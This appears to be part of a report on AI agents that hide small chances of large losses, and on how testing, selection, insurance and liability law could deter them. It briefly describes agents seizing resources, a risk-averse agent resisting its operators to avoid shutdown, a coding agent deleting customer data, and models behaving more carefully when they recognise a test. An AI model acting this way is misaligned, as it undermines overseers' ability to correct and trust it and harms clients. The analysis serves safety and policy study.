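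From 2020 to 2022, this agent earned 27.6% in total, and its largest fall from a peak was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for holding the fund. The rule and the training both contributed to the result. The rule reacts to signs of stress, so it would not have protected the agent from a crash that began in a calm market. When Duong and Huynh repeated the training from five random starting points, an agent trained with a different algorithm and rewarded only for profit had smaller falls on average, though it earned less. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter as much as a penalty for risk.

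A simpler penalty reduced the largest fall to 9.5%, but that agent earned only 5.9% over the three years. A developer who ranked agents by profit would discard this one.

### Agents that value extra resources less

Some AI safety researchers propose training agents to be risk-averse about resources such as money or computing power, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. They mainly want to make an agent with harmful goals prefer a modest reward for cooperating to a small chance of seizing much more. Suppose cooperating brings 1 unit for certain, while trying to seize resources brings a 10% chance of 50 units and otherwise nothing. The attempt yields 5 units on average, so an agent that maximises its average would try to seize the resources. An agent that values resources by their square root would cooperate, because it values the attempt at 0.71 and cooperation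 at 1.00.

Risk aversion works less well against hidden tail strategies. If others bear the loss, the agent with square-root utility values the tail policy at 1.01 and still prefers it to the safe policy. Only an agent with almost no use for the extra 0.05 would refuse. Even a risk-averse agent therefore needs a reward that reflects losses to other people.

Another objection is that developers can train and test an agent on small bets but cannot safely offer it a real chance to seize enormous resources, so they would have to assume that its caution carries over to high stakes. Evidence from language models gives little support for that assumption, since their gambling has changed with personas, labels and the freedom to vary their bets.

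Risk aversion could also backfire. An agent that dislikes uncertainty might try to remove the risk of being shut down or losing its resources, perhaps by resisting its operators. Whether it does depends largely on which option it regards as safe.

Many users would also not want a cautious agent. A company that makes thousands of small, independent decisions does best by maximising the average payoff of each, because gains and losses largely cancel out. They don't cancel out if all its agents make the same bet. A risk that looks small to an agent watching one account may be enormous when a million copies take it on the same day.

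### Changing what earns a high rank

In the earlier selection example, the developer tested 90 safe agents and 10 tail agents for 20 rounds each and kept the top ten. Suppose the developer instead drops some of the lowest scorers, breaking ties at random, and copies the remaining agents equally until there are 100 again.

| Selection rule | Tail agents in the next generation |
|---|---|
| Keep the top 10 | 82 |
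| Drop the bottom 50 | 16 |
| Drop the bottom 25 | 11 |
| Drop the bottom 10 | 9 |

Dropping the worst agents is much safer than keeping only the best, but it reduces the number of tail agents only if the developer drops a small enough share. Each tail agent has an 18% chance of a disaster during the test. If the developer drops a larger share than that, the extra agents dropped are all safe, and the tail agents that escaped disaster take their places. If the disaster rate were one in 10,000 rounds, dropping even 1% of the population would favour the tail agents.

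A safety floor disqualifies agents before the ranking begins, for example if they lose more than 10 in any round. In this test it would remove about two of the ten tail agents. If the developer then ranked the rest by score, the other eight would still take the top places. If the developer treated every agent above the floor as equally good, tail agents would make up about 8% of the next generation, but the developer could no longer choose better agents. A floor works best when agents are tested under the conditions that cause disasters, because all ten tail agents would then fail.

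The developer can also make the reward reflect the size of losses by scoring attempts on a fixed scale instead of by rank or relative to the group's spread. But some developers limit extreme rewards because a single huge penalty can destabilise training. If the reward could not fall below −1, the tail policy would average 1.03 and beat the safe one. As in the opening section's limited-liability example, the agent would have to bear at least 3.95 of the loss to prefer the safe policy, or about 499 if disasters occurred once in 10,000 rounds.

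For ordinary tasks, the developer has to decide how bad each kind of failure is. In the earlier programming example, the careful agent completes 90% of its tasks, while the reckless one completes 92% and deletes a customer's data in another 1%. If a completed task scores 1 and an ordinary failure scores 0, the penalty for deleting data must be greater than 2 for the careful agent to score higher. The true harm might justify a much larger penalty, but the developer can include in the reward only the harm that someone thought to measure.

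### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each independent run. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

According to the rule of three in statistics, if an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is higher if the agent fails even once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
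|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

An agent with no failures in 30,000 runs could still cause about 100 disasters over a million tasks. Developers can do that many runs when a task takes seconds in a simulator, but not when each run takes a week of work or uses real money.

The rule also requires independent runs. If a developer tests an agent 300 times on the same ten price histories, and whether the agent fails depends on the history, the test is closer to ten independent runs than 300. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

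A developer who tests many agents and keeps those with clean records may keep some that were only lucky. If 100 agents each fail in 1% of runs, about five of them will get through 300 runs without failing. The developer needs to test those five again on new runs before relying on the limit.

A *stress test* reduces the number of runs by causing the dangerous condition deliberately. The chance of a disaster from a market crash is

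chance of a crash × chance of a disaster if there is a crash

If crashes occur in one run in 1,000, and the agent handles 300 simulated crashes without a disaster, the chance that a crash will cause one is probably below one in 100,000 per run. Ordinary testing would need about 300,000 runs to show the same thing. But the calculation depends on an estimate of how often crashes happen, and it doesn't cover disasters with other causes.

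People have to imagine a disaster before they can test for it. The sampler that Greenberg and colleagues used could make the car in front brake or swerve more often, but it could not add a pedestrian, because the simulation had none. An automated adversary can widen the search, but only within the moves its simulator allows. Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal trained trading agents alongside an adversary that tried to reduce their returns. One version of their method was proven to converge, but only under strong assumptions, and the more practical version had no such proof.

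Some language models can recognise a test and behave more carefully in it. A developer can make tests more realistic or check how the agent behaves in real use, but usually nobody can create real versions of the disasters that most need testing.

### When the developer cannot pay

Since an agent has no wealth, liability can work only through the people who build, sell or use it. The developer chooses the reward and the tests, while the user chooses the task and the agent's permissions. Users will find it hard to notice when an agent follows a strategy that hides a small chance of a large loss.

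Even full liability may not deter a developer with little money. Suppose a developer has $10 million in assets. Leaving out a safety measure saves it $2 million but adds a 1% chance that its agent will cause other people a $500 million loss. The average harm is $5 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its average loss is $0.1 million. Leaving out the measure is profitable unless the developer has at least $200 million to lose.

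A *bond* is money that the developer deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent causes harm. This developer would need a bond 20 times the size of its assets. Even a rich developer might object. If it could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a $200 million bond would cost it $10 million a year, no matter how careful it was. Foster and Young made the same objection to deposits from skilled fund managers.

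In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. If an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose leaving out the safety measure also adds a 50% chance of a minor incident. Damages of $10 million per incident, which the developer could just afford, would cost it $5 million on average, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

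Weil's proposal depends on near misses being common. If the chance of a minor incident were 10%, the damages would have to be $50 million. This developer could pay only $10 million, so its average cost would be $1 million and it would still profit from leaving out the measure. A hidden tail strategy may produce no near misses. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and developers would have more reason to conceal minor incidents. The proposal would also require courts or legislatures to allow punitive damages even when nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

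### Insurance and copies that fail together

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of small firms. An insurer with enough money to cover the $500 million loss would charge the developer about $5 million more for leaving out the safety measure, which is more than the $2 million the developer would save. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the safety measure. If it charges everyone the same premium, the developer can skip the measure and keep the $2 million, much as risky thrifts benefited from flat-rate deposit insurance.

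*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer funded by the leading AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Competitors may understand one another's technology better than an outside insurer would, and they would have a reason to look for danger because they would share the losses. But sharing losses also weakens each member's incentive to avoid causing them. If five companies split all losses equally, a member that created $5 million of expected harm would bear only $1 million of it. The inspections and standards would have to compensate for this weaker incentive.

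Insurance works best when losses are independent, but copies of one AI agent can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year, so that claims average $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, $20 million would cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years. If they are copies with the same flaw and the same event triggers it in all of them, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. An insurer that set its premiums from the first few years of claims would probably have seen none, so it would charge too little to cover the $1 billion loss and would be taking a hidden tail risk itself.

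Human fund managers can also hold the same risk, as Rajan warned, but they usually judge it differently and sell at different times. Copies of an agent that receive the same information may act identically within seconds. If they all sell at once, they could cause the crash that harms them. Using models from several developers would reduce this danger only if those models do not share the same flaw. An operator can limit the total amount that all copies have at risk, in addition to the limit on each copy.

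### Draft liability laws

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one developer's plan for governing advanced AI, argues that liability for severe harm would create consequences for breaching the plan's other duties. But the plan states this liability only as a principle, and someone would still have to turn it into a workable legal standard.

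In the autumn of 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could also deter people whose companies are too small to pay damages, though prosecutors would usually need to show that someone was at fault.

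Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Trump administration also wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who should pay. In Europe, some politicians want to fill the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate that includes harm during testing, before a developer has sold anything.

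The most ambitious American proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which is not yet law. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026. The Act would introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

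*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use or release. This arrangement resembles bank examination, which seems to have restrained thrifts more than written rules alone did. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft has one Republican sponsor.

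Whether the liability clause would deter hidden tail strategies depends on how courts read it. It would presumably cover an agent that broke into another company's computers. But it might not cover one that lost its own client's savings on a permitted trade, because the client may not count as a third party and had asked for that kind of trade.
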